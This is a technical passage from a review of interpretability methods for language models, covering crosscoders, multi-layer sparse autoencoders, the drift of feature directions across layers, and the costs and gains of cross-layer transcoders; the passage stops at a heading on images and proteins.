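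The loss changed roughly linearly with the window size $K$, from one extreme to the other. If features typically spanned, say, five layers, the loss would have fallen steeply up to $K = 5$ and then leveled off. A crosscoder with windows did about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same compute, so no window size kept most of the benefit for a fraction of the compute. These results fit a mixture of features, some confined to a few layers and some spread across most of the model.

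The weakly causal version used compute slightly less efficiently than SAEs and slightly more efficiently than the full crosscoder. It needed three to four times as many features as the full crosscoder for the same performance, probably in part because a feature that reads one layer can't combine evidence from several. Most of its compute goes to the decoder, and Lindsey and colleagues note that faster software that skips inactive features might let it reach the same loss as SAEs with less compute.

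Computing resources still limit how many layers a public crosscoder covers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released weakly causal crosscoders for every size of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each covers only four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. In the largest model, these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. If that model formed a concept at layer 20 and cancelled it by layer 30, the crosscoder would not capture it.

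To save compute, McDougall and colleagues started training their crosscoder from existing single-layer SAEs. Joining the SAEs gave them several features for nearly the same concept, so they went through the layers in order and skipped any feature that closely resembled one they had already chosen. By the end of training, the feature directions were still fairly similar to those of the original SAEs. The researchers take this as a sign that single-layer features are good approximations of what a crosscoder needs. But the crosscoder may have stayed close to the SAEs because it started there, and a random start might have led to different features.

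Lindsey and colleagues had a similar impression from crosscoders that did not start from SAEs. They report, anecdotally, that features strongest at a particular layer looked much like those of an SAE trained on that layer and seemed about as easy to interpret.

### Does a feature draw on all its layers?

Lindsey and colleagues compared the lengths of each feature's decoder directions to see how many layers it spans. In a random sample of 50 features, most peaked at one layer and faded, often gradually, in the layers around it. Many had a substantial length at most or all of the 18 layers. Barez and colleagues cite crosscoders as evidence that the model represents some features consistently across layers, without recomputing them at each one.

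Decoder lengths show where a feature writes, but not where its activation comes from. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measure the two separately. Norm coherence uses the length of feature $i$'s direction at each layer:

$$c_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert}{\max_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert}$$

Functional coherence uses the feature's dependence on each layer, $S_i^\ell$. To measure this, they set one layer's vector to zero in the crosscoder's input, leave the other layers alone, and record how much the feature's activation changes as a proportion of its original value:

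$$S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(x_{\text{without } \ell})}{z_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|\,\right], \qquad c_i^{\text{func}} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

Here $x$ is the set of vectors from all the layers, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The ratio is only meaningful on tokens where the feature is active, because otherwise the denominator is close to zero. The language model runs normally throughout, so this tests the crosscoder's encoder, not the model.

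Both scores range from 1 to the number of layers. Suppose that removing layer 10 lowers the activation of "Texas" by 90%, removing layer 11 lowers it by 10%, and removing any other layer does nothing. The functional coherence is then (0.9 + 0.1) / 0.9, or about 1.1. If removing any one of eight layers lowers the activation by the same amount, and removing any other layer does nothing, the functional coherence is 8.

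Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models. For Pythia 410M, norm coherence averaged above 7 out of 8, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. The typical feature therefore wrote to all eight layers with similar strength but depended on far fewer. A feature can score 2 while depending on more than two layers. For example, one that depends 70% on one layer and 10% on each of the other seven scores 1.4 / 0.7 = 2.

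Two differences from Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder make the high norm coherence less surprising. These crosscoders use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens and doesn't penalize decoder norm, whereas Lindsey and colleagues used a summed penalty that did. Their crosscoder also covered a whole model, whose first and last layers have less in common than eight neighboring layers in the middle.

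Functional coherence can also be low simply because, as Demou and colleagues point out, the loss has no term that rewards a feature for using several layers. The residual stream carries information forward, so one layer's vector will often be enough to show that "Texas" is present, and reading the other seven may add little.

Demou and colleagues treat low functional coherence as a failure of the standard crosscoder. I think that goes too far.

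Every feature in a weakly causal crosscoder reads only one layer and so has a functional coherence of exactly 1, yet this variant is among those that suit circuit work. If "Texas" really persists through eight layers, a feature can detect it at one of them and correctly describe all eight. The description is wrong if the feature writes "Texas" to a layer where the model has no such concept, but functional coherence doesn't measure this error. To check for it, a researcher would need to examine each layer directly, for example by removing the feature's direction at that layer and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

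Given this result, an active crosscoder feature is weaker evidence that its concept is present at every layer where the feature has a long decoder direction. If the "Texas" feature is active and has long decoder directions at layers 8 to 15, the encoder may have found evidence of Texas at only one of those layers. Its presence at the others is then an extrapolation from what was usual in the training data.

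### Shared weights and missing layers

To make features depend on more layers, Demou and colleagues changed the crosscoder's weights and its training. They call the result a factorized masked crosscoder, or fmxcoder.

In a standard crosscoder, a feature's directions at layers 10 and 11 are separate sets of numbers, so training can change one without affecting the other. Factorization builds them from shared parts. In the simpler of the two versions they tried,

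$$d_i^\ell = \sum_r U_{ir}\, V_{\ell r}\, w_r$$

All features share the same parts, and each part $r$ has a direction $w_r$ and a pattern $V_{\ell r}$ of strengths across layers. Feature $i$ has only one number of its own for each part, $U_{ir}$, which determines how much of that part it uses. If training raises $U_{ir}$, the feature's direction changes at every layer where part $r$ appears. The encoder weights have the same form. The main results use a more flexible version called a tensor ring, which lets the same layer pattern act differently for different features. Both versions have about as many parameters as the standard crosscoder, so any improvement isn't due to size.

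During training, random masking gives each layer's vector a 5% chance of being set to zero before the encoder reads it, but the crosscoder still has to rebuild all eight original vectors. At least one layer is missing on $1 - 0.95^8$, or about 34%, of tokens. If a feature reads only layer 10, it disappears whenever that layer is missing, and the reconstruction gets worse at every layer it would have written to. A feature that reads several layers loses only part of its activation when one is missing.

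On Pythia 410M, average functional coherence rose from about 2 to about 4 only when factorization and masking were combined. Demou and colleagues' explanation is that masking a standard crosscoder only adjusts the layers a feature already uses, because each layer has separate weights. Factorization connects those weights, and masking encourages the feature to spread across layers during training.

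### What the changes improved

The next table compares the methods on reconstruction and on six classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language, topic or sentiment. For each task, Demou and colleagues picked the single feature that best separated the classes and measured its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 100. Reconstruction errors can be compared within a row but not between models.

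| | Per-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorized | Factorized and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reconstruction error (lower is better)** | | | | |
| GPT-2 small | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.58 | 3.29 | 2.03 | 2.07 |
| **Average F1 (higher is better)** | | | | |
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
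| Pythia 410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder had the highest reconstruction error on all four models. Factorization cut that error by 29% to 50%, enough to clearly beat the SAEs on GPT-2. On the two Pythia models, the factorized crosscoder and the SAEs had about equal error, though the SAEs explained very slightly more of the variance. On Gemma, the largest of the four models, the factorized crosscoder's error was still 28% higher than the SAEs'.

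These results don't contradict Lindsey and colleagues' finding that crosscoders beat SAEs with the same total number of features. Demou and colleagues' crosscoders use 16,384 features, with an average of 64 active per token, to describe eight layers. An SAE with the same settings has that many features for a single layer, so eight SAEs would have eight times as many in total.

F1 scores did not rise with functional coherence. Factorization without masking had the highest F1 score on every model, even though it left functional coherence at about 2 on Pythia 410M. Adding masking doubled the coherence on that model but lowered the F1 score by 6 points, and it lowered the scores on the other models by 5 to 9 points. So the improvement in classification came from sharing weights, and making features depend on more layers reduced it.

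The baselines in this comparison may also be weak. On a task with two classes of equal size, a classifier that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 score of 67, higher than every SAE average. Demou and colleagues also report that factorized crosscoders separate the classes by a much wider margin, but their measure of separation grows with the size of the activations. They did not fix the lengths of the decoder directions, so larger activations could explain some of the difference.

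They then asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, whether each feature's strongest tokens shared a meaning or only a surface pattern such as punctuation. The table leaves out features that fit neither category clearly:

| | Standard: meaning | Standard: surface | Factorized and masked: meaning | Factorized and masked: surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 160 | 2,948 | 2,045 | 5,934 |
| Pythia 410M | 128 | 3,184 | 1,324 | 9,074 |
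| Pythia 1.4B | 399 | 8,693 | 1,195 | 8,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 | 6,624 | 3,319 | 4,153 |

The number of features with a shared meaning rose by a factor of 3 to 13. One such feature in Gemma responded to US states and cities, including Pennsylvania, Philadelphia and Florida, and had a functional coherence of 6.9 out of 8. A digit feature in the same dictionary scored 1.0. Their norm coherence was much closer, at 6.7 and 5.8, so decoder lengths alone would barely have distinguished them.

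This is the best evidence that the combined method finds more of the concepts people want to follow. It doesn't show that masking is responsible, because the comparison leaves out crosscoders that use factorization alone. The comparison also leaves out SAEs, which may have at least as many meaningful features. Demou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini isn't always reliable at distinguishing a shared meaning from a shared grammatical role.

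Stronger masking increases the trade-off. In tests on Pythia 410M, hiding each layer 10% of the time brought functional coherence to about 4.1, but F1 fell by as much as 14 points compared with no masking. Shrinking the factorized weights to an eighth of their size worsened reconstruction but hardly affected coherence. Demou and colleagues give no rule for choosing how much to mask when the crosscoder's eventual use is unknown.

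All the main results come from one training run per model and method, with one dictionary size and one way of enforcing sparsity. The crosscoders cover layers 2 to 9 of GPT-2's 12, layers 8 to 15 of the Pythia models' 24, and layers 9 to 16 of Gemma's 26, counting from zero. They leave out the first layers, where the model starts to combine words into larger units, and the last layers, where it finalizes its next-token prediction. Functional coherence could be quite different in a crosscoder that covered a whole model, because information at one end of the model is less likely to be readable at the other.

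## Where are representations rewritten?

"Rewritten" can mean several things. Suppose that after layer 10, the residual stream at "Dallas" contains "Texas" with a strength of 3 along a direction $d$. Layer 11 could amplify it, carry it on along a new direction $e$, or use it to compute a different feature:

| What layer 11 does | What it adds | Direction of "Texas" afterward | When the result is active |
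|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifies "Texas" | 1 unit along $d$ | Unchanged | On the same tokens as before |
| Carries "Texas" on in a new direction | 3 units along $e$, at right angles to $d$ | Cosine of 0.71 with $d$ | On the same tokens as before |
| Computes "Austin" from "Texas" and "capital" | A new direction for "Austin" | Unchanged | On only some of the tokens where "Texas" is active |

In the second case the old direction $d$ is still there, because layers only add to the stream, and the combined vector $3d + 3e$ points halfway between $d$ and $e$. To move "Texas" entirely onto $e$, layer 11 would also have to add $-3d$.

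To detect amplification, a researcher can measure how much the layer writes along $d$. To detect a new direction, they need to estimate the direction at each layer separately and check whether the two features are active on the same tokens. If the tokens differ, the layer may have computed something new, and suppressing "Texas" should then weaken "Austin". That effect alone doesn't show that the layer computed something new, because suppressing "Texas" would also weaken a copy of it along $e$.

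### One direction for all layers

The oldest way to follow features through a model is to train a single dictionary for all its layers, so that each feature has one fixed direction. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, did this for the 12 layers of BERT, an early Google language model, treating the vector at each layer as a separate training example. They scored a feature's strength at a layer by averaging its 1,000 largest activations there. The scores changed smoothly with depth, as early features faded and more abstract ones built up over several layers.

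One of their features came to represent the verb "left", as in "he left the city". At layer 0, it was just as active on other senses of the word, such as "left hand". By layer 4, a simple classifier using only this feature identified the verb with an F1 score of 96.5, about the same as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech (96.3).

A fixed direction can still represent different things at different layers. Another feature responded to parentheses and numbers at layers 4 and 6, and to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)" only from layer 8. Yun and colleagues count this as one feature that develops gradually. A crosscoder would need at least two features to represent it, because each crosscoder feature has to be active on the same inputs at every layer.

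The smooth curves also don't show that a feature stays active on any particular token, because the 1,000 strongest tokens can differ between layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) studied this directly by training a single SAE on all layers of a model, mainly using the Pythia family. They expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on.

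Across 10 million tokens, individual features were active at many layers. Lawson and colleagues measured this spread by the variance of the layer number at which a feature is active. The average variance for a single feature was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together. It would have been 0% if every feature had been active at only one layer. On a single token, though, a feature's variance was only about 1% to 10% of its overall variance.

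An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a feature is equally active at layers 3 and 4 on one token, and at layers 9 and 10 on another. The variance in the layer where it is active is 0.25 on each token but 9.25 over both, so the single-token share is 2.7%. A figure in this range therefore rules out most features staying active through much of the model, but a feature can still be active at more than one layer on a token.

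One possible reason is that directions change. If the direction for "Texas" turns far enough, the feature for the old direction switches off and another switches on, although the model has represented the concept throughout. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, a learned linear map that converts each layer's vectors into a form closer to the last layer's. The maps made features modestly more persistent on single tokens, but over many tokens the spread across layers fell to around 40%. Drift that such a map can undo is therefore not the whole explanation. The SAE's sparsity rule may also contribute. It keeps only the 32 largest activations at each layer, so a feature can drop out because others have grown, even if its own direction has not changed.

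### A separate direction at each layer

A crosscoder has the opposite limitation. Its "Texas" feature can change direction from layer to layer and still be the same feature, but it has only one activation per token, so it can't show "Texas" disappearing at layer 12 on one prompt and persisting on another. Lawson and colleagues considered this kind of design but abandoned it, partly because it wouldn't have given them per-layer activations to plot.

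Lindsey and colleagues found that most features in their 18-layer crosscoder peak at one layer. They also compared each feature's decoder directions across layers. The directions were much more similar than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially, even between layers where the feature remained strong.

The features varied a lot. One kept a fairly stable direction wherever it was strong, another changed direction about as fast as it faded, and a third persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. If a researcher trained an SAE at every layer and matched features by direction, as SAE Match does, the third would probably appear as a series of unrelated features.

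Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the residual stream isn't just passing these features along. But the drift in a crosscoder feature's decoder direction can also include new computation. Demou and colleagues found that a typical feature's activation depends on only about two layers, even when it writes to all eight. Suppose the encoder detects "Texas" at layer 10. The feature's decoder direction at layer 18 will be whatever helps reconstruct that layer when "Texas" was present at layer 10. If the model has usually computed "the American South" by then, the direction will include that too. The "Texas" direction would appear to rotate, although the model had used "Texas" to compute a different feature.

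### What happens across one MLP

To see how a single MLP changes features, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP, $x$, and the MLP's output, $m$. The encoder reads only $x$, but the decoder rebuilds both:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{pre}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \hat{m} = W_{\text{post}}\,z + b_{\text{post}}$$

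This differs from a transcoder, which rebuilds only $m$. Each feature has one direction in $W_{\text{pre}}$ and another in $W_{\text{post}}$, and comparing their lengths shows where the feature belongs. The features fell into three clear groups:

- Some had a direction almost entirely in the stream before the MLP. The MLP wrote little or nothing for them.
- Some had substantial directions in both places.
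- Some had a direction almost entirely in the MLP's output, so they appear to be newly computed.

The shared group helps explain drift. Lindsey and colleagues took the features with 30% to 70% of their decoder length in the MLP output, a range they call arbitrary, and compared each feature's two directions. These would be nearly the same if the MLP were only amplifying the features. On average they were only weakly positively related, and the amount varied widely between features. The MLP seems to pass many features on unchanged except for their direction.

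The result comes from a preliminary research note, and it depends on the crosscoder's assumption that one activation can describe a feature on both sides of the MLP. If the MLP responded to "Texas" only in sentences about politics, the crosscoder might still fit a single "Texas" feature that averages over political and other sentences.

The same crosscoder can show which features a newly computed feature came from, using the calculation used for links between transcoder features. One new feature responded to words for uniqueness, including "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were features for individual words of this kind in specific contexts. Lindsey and colleagues often saw features for particular instances feeding into a more abstract one, though they describe the evidence as anecdotal.

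Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, looked for new features in GPT-2 small by comparing activations in neighboring layers. Some combinations of features resembled logic gates. For example, on the tokens where a layer-2 feature for Estonia was active, two layer-1 features were each active at least 99.9% of the time, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. This is consistent with layer 2 computing "Estonia" as an AND of the two, but it is weaker evidence than a causal test. When Balcells and colleagues removed features, the effects were only weakly related to the correlations between activations.

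### How small turns add up

Even a modest contribution from an MLP can turn a feature. If the stream contains 3 units of "Texas" along $d$ and the MLP adds 1 unit at right angles, the cosine between the old and new directions is

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.95$$

This is a turn of about 18 degrees, which any matching method would count as the same feature. To see what happens over many layers, write each direction as a mixture of the previous one and a new part $u_\ell$ at right angles to it, with all vectors of length one:

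$$d_{\ell+1} = c\,d_\ell + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;u_\ell$$

After two steps, the cosine with the starting direction is $c^2 + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,(d_0 \cdot u_1)$. If the turns are independent, $u_1$ has no tendency to point toward or away from $d_0$, so the last term is zero on average. The expected cosine after $n$ steps is then $c^n$, and for ten steps at 0.95,

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Someone using the layer-10 direction to look for "Texas" at layer 20 would measure a signal of strength 6 as only 3.6. The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence:

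| Layers apart | Independent turns | Every turn in the same plane and direction | Turns that alternate back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.77 | −0.02 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Neighboring cosines of 0.95 are thus compatible with anything from no lasting change to a complete reversal. Researchers have to compare distant layers directly.

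*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measured how the directions for 17 concepts, including formality and credibility, change across layers in 29 models. At each layer, the concept's direction was the average vector for sentences that express the concept minus the average for matched sentences that don't. Henry divided each model's depth into regions around the layers where this difference was clearest, about two per concept. The cosine between a concept's directions at the first and last layers of its main region averaged 0.285. Estimation noise alone would have given about 0.970.

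A cosine of 0.285 indicates a much larger change than the 0.60 in the example. If the turns at the ten steps were independent, the cosine at each step would have to average about 0.88 to produce it. The turning was uneven, with an average cosine of 0.62 at the sharpest step.

Henry describes directions as rotating while a concept forms and then settling, but the evidence for settling is mixed. At the boundaries between regions, the average cosine over one step was 0.828, so directions were often still moving. Removing a concept's direction just after a region worked no better than removing it at another layer of similar depth.

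These measurements also can't fully separate a new direction from a new feature. By a late layer, a formal sentence may have led the model to predict formal words, and the difference between the averages will include that prediction. So 0.285 is good evidence that a direction found at one layer shouldn't be used unchanged at a distant one, but weaker evidence that the later layer represents the same concept in a different direction.

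### Early layers and late layers

Which layers change the most depends on how change is measured. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* compares the directions of features in adjacent layers. In GPT-2 small, 86.8% of the features at layer 0 had no counterpart at layer 1 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. Only 16.0% had no counterpart from layer 1 to layer 2, and 60% to 70% of features persisted at later steps. In Gemma 2 2B, 82.8% had no counterpart at the first step and 51.9% had none at the second, but the share fell below 5% at later steps.

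Balcells and colleagues used the same GPT-2 SAEs but compared activations. They counted a feature as passed through if its correlation with a feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. By this standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the proportion rose to 80% in the later layers. Some features lasted several layers, such as one for panic and anxiety that continued from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

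The two results could both be right. In the first layers, many features may change direction while staying active on mostly the same tokens. In later layers, directions may stay roughly similar while the features become more selective. For example, Balcells and colleagues describe a feature for "evidence" in any context that leads to one for evidence in court.

The cutoffs make it hard to be sure where representations are rewritten. A cosine of 0.3 allows a turn of more than 70 degrees, so a feature can change a great deal and still pass the first test. The second test's cutoff, a correlation of 0.95, is very strict. Neither comparison has a same-layer baseline, so some of the apparent change probably comes from the dictionaries.

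Balcells and colleagues checked whether the features that disappeared were still in the next layer, in the part of the activations that its SAE failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of these features, but they searched along each feature's old direction, so the test would have missed any feature whose direction had changed.

The MLPs may also create new features in bursts. Laptev and colleagues traced features in Gemma 2 2B back to their sources and found that many features in layers 0 to 5 had no active predecessor. Features coming only from an MLP became more common around layer 18, then less common.

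Another approach uses no dictionaries and measures the cosine similarity between what each layer writes and the whole vector already in the residual stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, interpret a positive cosine as strengthening existing features, a negative one as erasing them, and zero as writing something new. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, on grade-school math problems, the cosine was near zero at the first layer, then mostly positive for a while, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle it turned sharply positive, and from there the layers mainly strengthened existing features.

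Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) repeated the measurement in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, using three sets of problems and 12 models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family and its derivatives. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model and problem set, the change from erasing to strengthening came between 56% and 75% of the way through the model. Its position changed little with model size or problem difficulty.

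This measure can hide new features, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the stream contains 6 units of "Texas", and a layer adds 1 unit of "Texas" and 3 of "Austin", where the two directions are at right angles. The cosine between the layer's update and the stream is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. This positive value suggests strengthening, even though most of what the layer wrote was new.

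In their second, more informative experiment, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' outputs changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had relatively little effect on what later layers computed, though the second-half layers still mattered for the prediction. Skipping one of them only at earlier tokens barely affected later tokens. A feature that other computations build on is therefore more likely to form in the first half, at least on problems like these.

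Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose a sequence of four stages that fits much of this evidence. They deleted layers and swapped neighboring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, none larger than 6.9 billion parameters. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy, but changing the first layer severely damaged their performance.

In the first stage, *detokenization*, the model combines neighboring tokens into words and names. Early attention heads concentrate on the last few tokens, and the large change in directions after layer 0 is what one would expect if the stream stopped representing isolated tokens there. In the second stage, *feature engineering*, the model builds features from context but makes little progress toward its answer. Lad and colleagues checked this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step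 to an intermediate vector to see what the model would predict at that point.

The *prediction ensembling* stage starts about halfway through the model. Many neurons together promote likely next tokens, and the intermediate predictions approach the final one. The last stage, *residual sharpening*, has the highest density of neurons that suppress particular tokens. Lad and colleagues suggest that these neurons may also delete features the model no longer needs.

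Csordás and colleagues instead found most of the erasing in the first half. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a neuron can lower one token's score without removing much of the stream. Lad and colleagues also stress that the stages overlap and describe averages over many tokens. A particular concept may change at different layers, so the stages can help narrow down where to look for "Texas" but can't identify the layer where it changes in a given prompt.

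## What does a cross-layer transcoder gain?

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace a chain of per-layer transcoder (PLT) features with a single feature, so its graphs are shorter and usually leave less of the computation in error nodes. However, the dictionary grows with the square of the number of layers, and the shorter path may leave out real steps in the model's computation.

### One encoder, many decoders

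A CLT feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In Ameisen and colleagues' design, with $x^\ell$ as the input of the MLP at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ as its output,

$$z^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z^k$$

The prediction for layer 10 is a sum of ten terms, one from the features at each of layers 1 to 10. The features at layer 10 only have to add what the features at earlier layers have not predicted.

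The loss covers all the layers at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\, \lVert D_i \rVert\, z_i\big)$$

The second sum runs over every feature at every layer, and $D_i$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder directions joined end to end. The function tanh is close to its input for small values and levels off at 1 for large ones, and the constant $c$ sets how soon it levels off. A clearly active feature therefore adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty however strong it is, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

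As in a crosscoder with the joint norm, extending a feature to more layers adds little to its sparsity penalty, and almost nothing once tanh has leveled off. Ten PLT features doing the same job would incur ten times the penalty of one. Training therefore favors features that span layers, even where the model itself recomputes the concept at each layer.

### Adding up an edge

In an attribution graph, one feature can now reach another through several MLP outputs. The edge adds up these contributions. For a source $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and a target $t$ at layer $\ell_t$,

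$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top} J_\ell\, e_t$$

where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the direction the source writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the target's encoder direction, and $J_\ell$ carries a vector from layer $\ell$ to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum stops at the layer before the target's, because the target reads the stream before its own layer's MLP has written anything.

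Suppose a "Dallas" feature at layer 4 has an activation of 4, and a "Texas" feature on the same token reads at layer 7. If the products for layers 4, 5 and 6 are 0.20, 0.15 and −0.05, they add up to 0.3, and the edge is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The graph shows only the 1.2, so a researcher has to look at the separate terms to see that two-thirds of it comes from layer 4 and that layer 6 slightly reduces it.

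### Counting the cost

A PLT needs one decoder matrix per layer. In a CLT, each layer needs one for its own features and one for the features of every earlier layer, so a model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$:

| Model | Layers | Decoder matrices, PLTs | Decoder matrices, CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 16 | 136 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 26 | 351 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 36 | 666 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 62 | 1,953 |

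A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) have the same number of encoder matrices. In a 26-layer model, the average CLT feature has one encoder direction and 13.5 decoder directions, while a PLT feature has one of each. The CLT therefore has about seven times as many parameters for the same number of features.

The computing time can still be moderate. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours on a single Nvidia H100 GPU. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate about 3,800 hours.

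Memory is a harder limit. The smaller of these CLTs would have about 67 billion parameters, roughly 25 times as many as the model it describes. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report that 16 bits are enough to store each parameter, but that the Adam optimizer's two running averages for it generally need 32 bits each. That makes 10 bytes per parameter, or 670 gigabytes before counting gradients, which is more than the 640 gigabytes of GPU memory in a server with eight H100s. PLTs have fewer parameters per feature, and researchers can train them a few layers at a time, which a CLT doesn't allow.

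Public software has made it feasible for academic groups to train small CLTs. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained one for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features per layer in 17 hours on eight H100s. They saved the model's activations to disk before training. Compression shrank these from about 20 terabytes to 4 but introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

### The original comparison

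Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs and sets of PLTs for an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million features in each. As a baseline, they used the model's own neurons, setting any below a threshold to zero. Most of their test prompts were short passages that stop just before a token the model predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

| | CLT | PLTs | What the figures describe |
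|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | One pair of graphs, for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | One pair of graphs, for "Examiner interviews are available via" |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | The same pair |
| Same next token as the original model | About 50% | Lower | A whole test set |

Path length here is the average number of edges on a graph's paths from the prompt's tokens to the output, with each path weighted by its influence. The CLT's average is lower partly because the CLT merges the chain of Copenhagen features found in the PLT graph.

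The next-token figure is an average over many prompts, but the others come from single examples. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged path lengths and both scores over 260 prompts, and their charts show that CLTs did better on these averages too. Moving from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change they made to the method. CLT features also did better than PLT features on two automatic measures of interpretability, and both kinds of feature did much better than neurons.

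Errors compound along a path, so the difference in path length probably explains most of the gap between the two replacement scores. If every step gets 80% of its input from features, the share of a 2.3-step path that is free of error is $0.80^{2.3}$, or about 0.60. At 78% and 3.7 steps, it is $0.78^{3.7}$, or about 0.40. These are close to the actual scores of 0.61 and 0.37, although the path lengths come from a different prompt.

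With the CLT's 80% and the PLTs' 3.7 steps, the result would be only 0.44. So the CLT seems to gain mainly from having fewer steps where error can enter, and much less from explaining each step better. This is a real advantage if the model's own computation is that short. If it isn't, the CLT gets a higher replacement score by leaving steps out.

Larger CLTs improved the scores, with diminishing returns, but their features became more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger models are also harder to describe. A CLT with 10 million features for the 18-layer model had a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. A CLT with 30 million features for Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active.

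### The same number of features is not the same cost

The graphs in the table come from a CLT and a set of PLTs with 10 million features each. The research model has MLPs in 17 of its 18 layers, so a CLT feature has nine decoder directions on average. The CLT therefore has about five times as many parameters as the PLTs, and some of its advantage could come from this larger size.

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders using the same amount of training compute. CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others. A CLT needs far fewer features to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra compute each feature requires. CLTs might have done even better if the training software had skipped inactive features. This would save more compute for a CLT, which spends most of its compute on decoding.

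Lindsey and colleagues found a moderate advantage for CLTs on GPT-2 in a comparison that controlled for size. They gave the PLTs four times as many features as the CLT, so that the parameter counts were roughly equal, and trained both on 100 million tokens. The advantage held across 260 prompts when a few hundred features or fewer were active per token, and the ordering was the same on Llama 3.2 1B. This comparison is better evidence about the typical gain than the gap between 0.61 and 0.37, which comes from one prompt and doesn't control for size.

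### Cheaper substitutes

Adding a linear skip connection to each PLT might capture some of the advantage of CLTs while using less compute. The skip connection multiplies the MLP's input by a matrix and adds the result to the PLT's prediction.

On GPT-2, skip connections lowered the reconstruction error of PLTs but mostly made their replacement scores slightly worse. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the connections also pass along errors from earlier layers. Everything a skip connection carries counts toward reconstruction, but only the part that earlier features wrote counts toward the replacement score. This difference is a reason not to rank different designs by reconstruction error alone. On Llama, skip connections helped overall, though less than a CLT did.

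Sharing decoder weights looks more promising. In an incremental CLT, each layer's features share one decoder matrix with the matching features of all earlier layers. This takes no more compute than PLTs with the same number of features. The design did about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters, and adding a skip connection brought it to about the level of a CLT. Lindsey and colleagues were still investigating why, but the result suggests that a CLT may not need a separate matrix for every pair of layers.

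### Images and proteins

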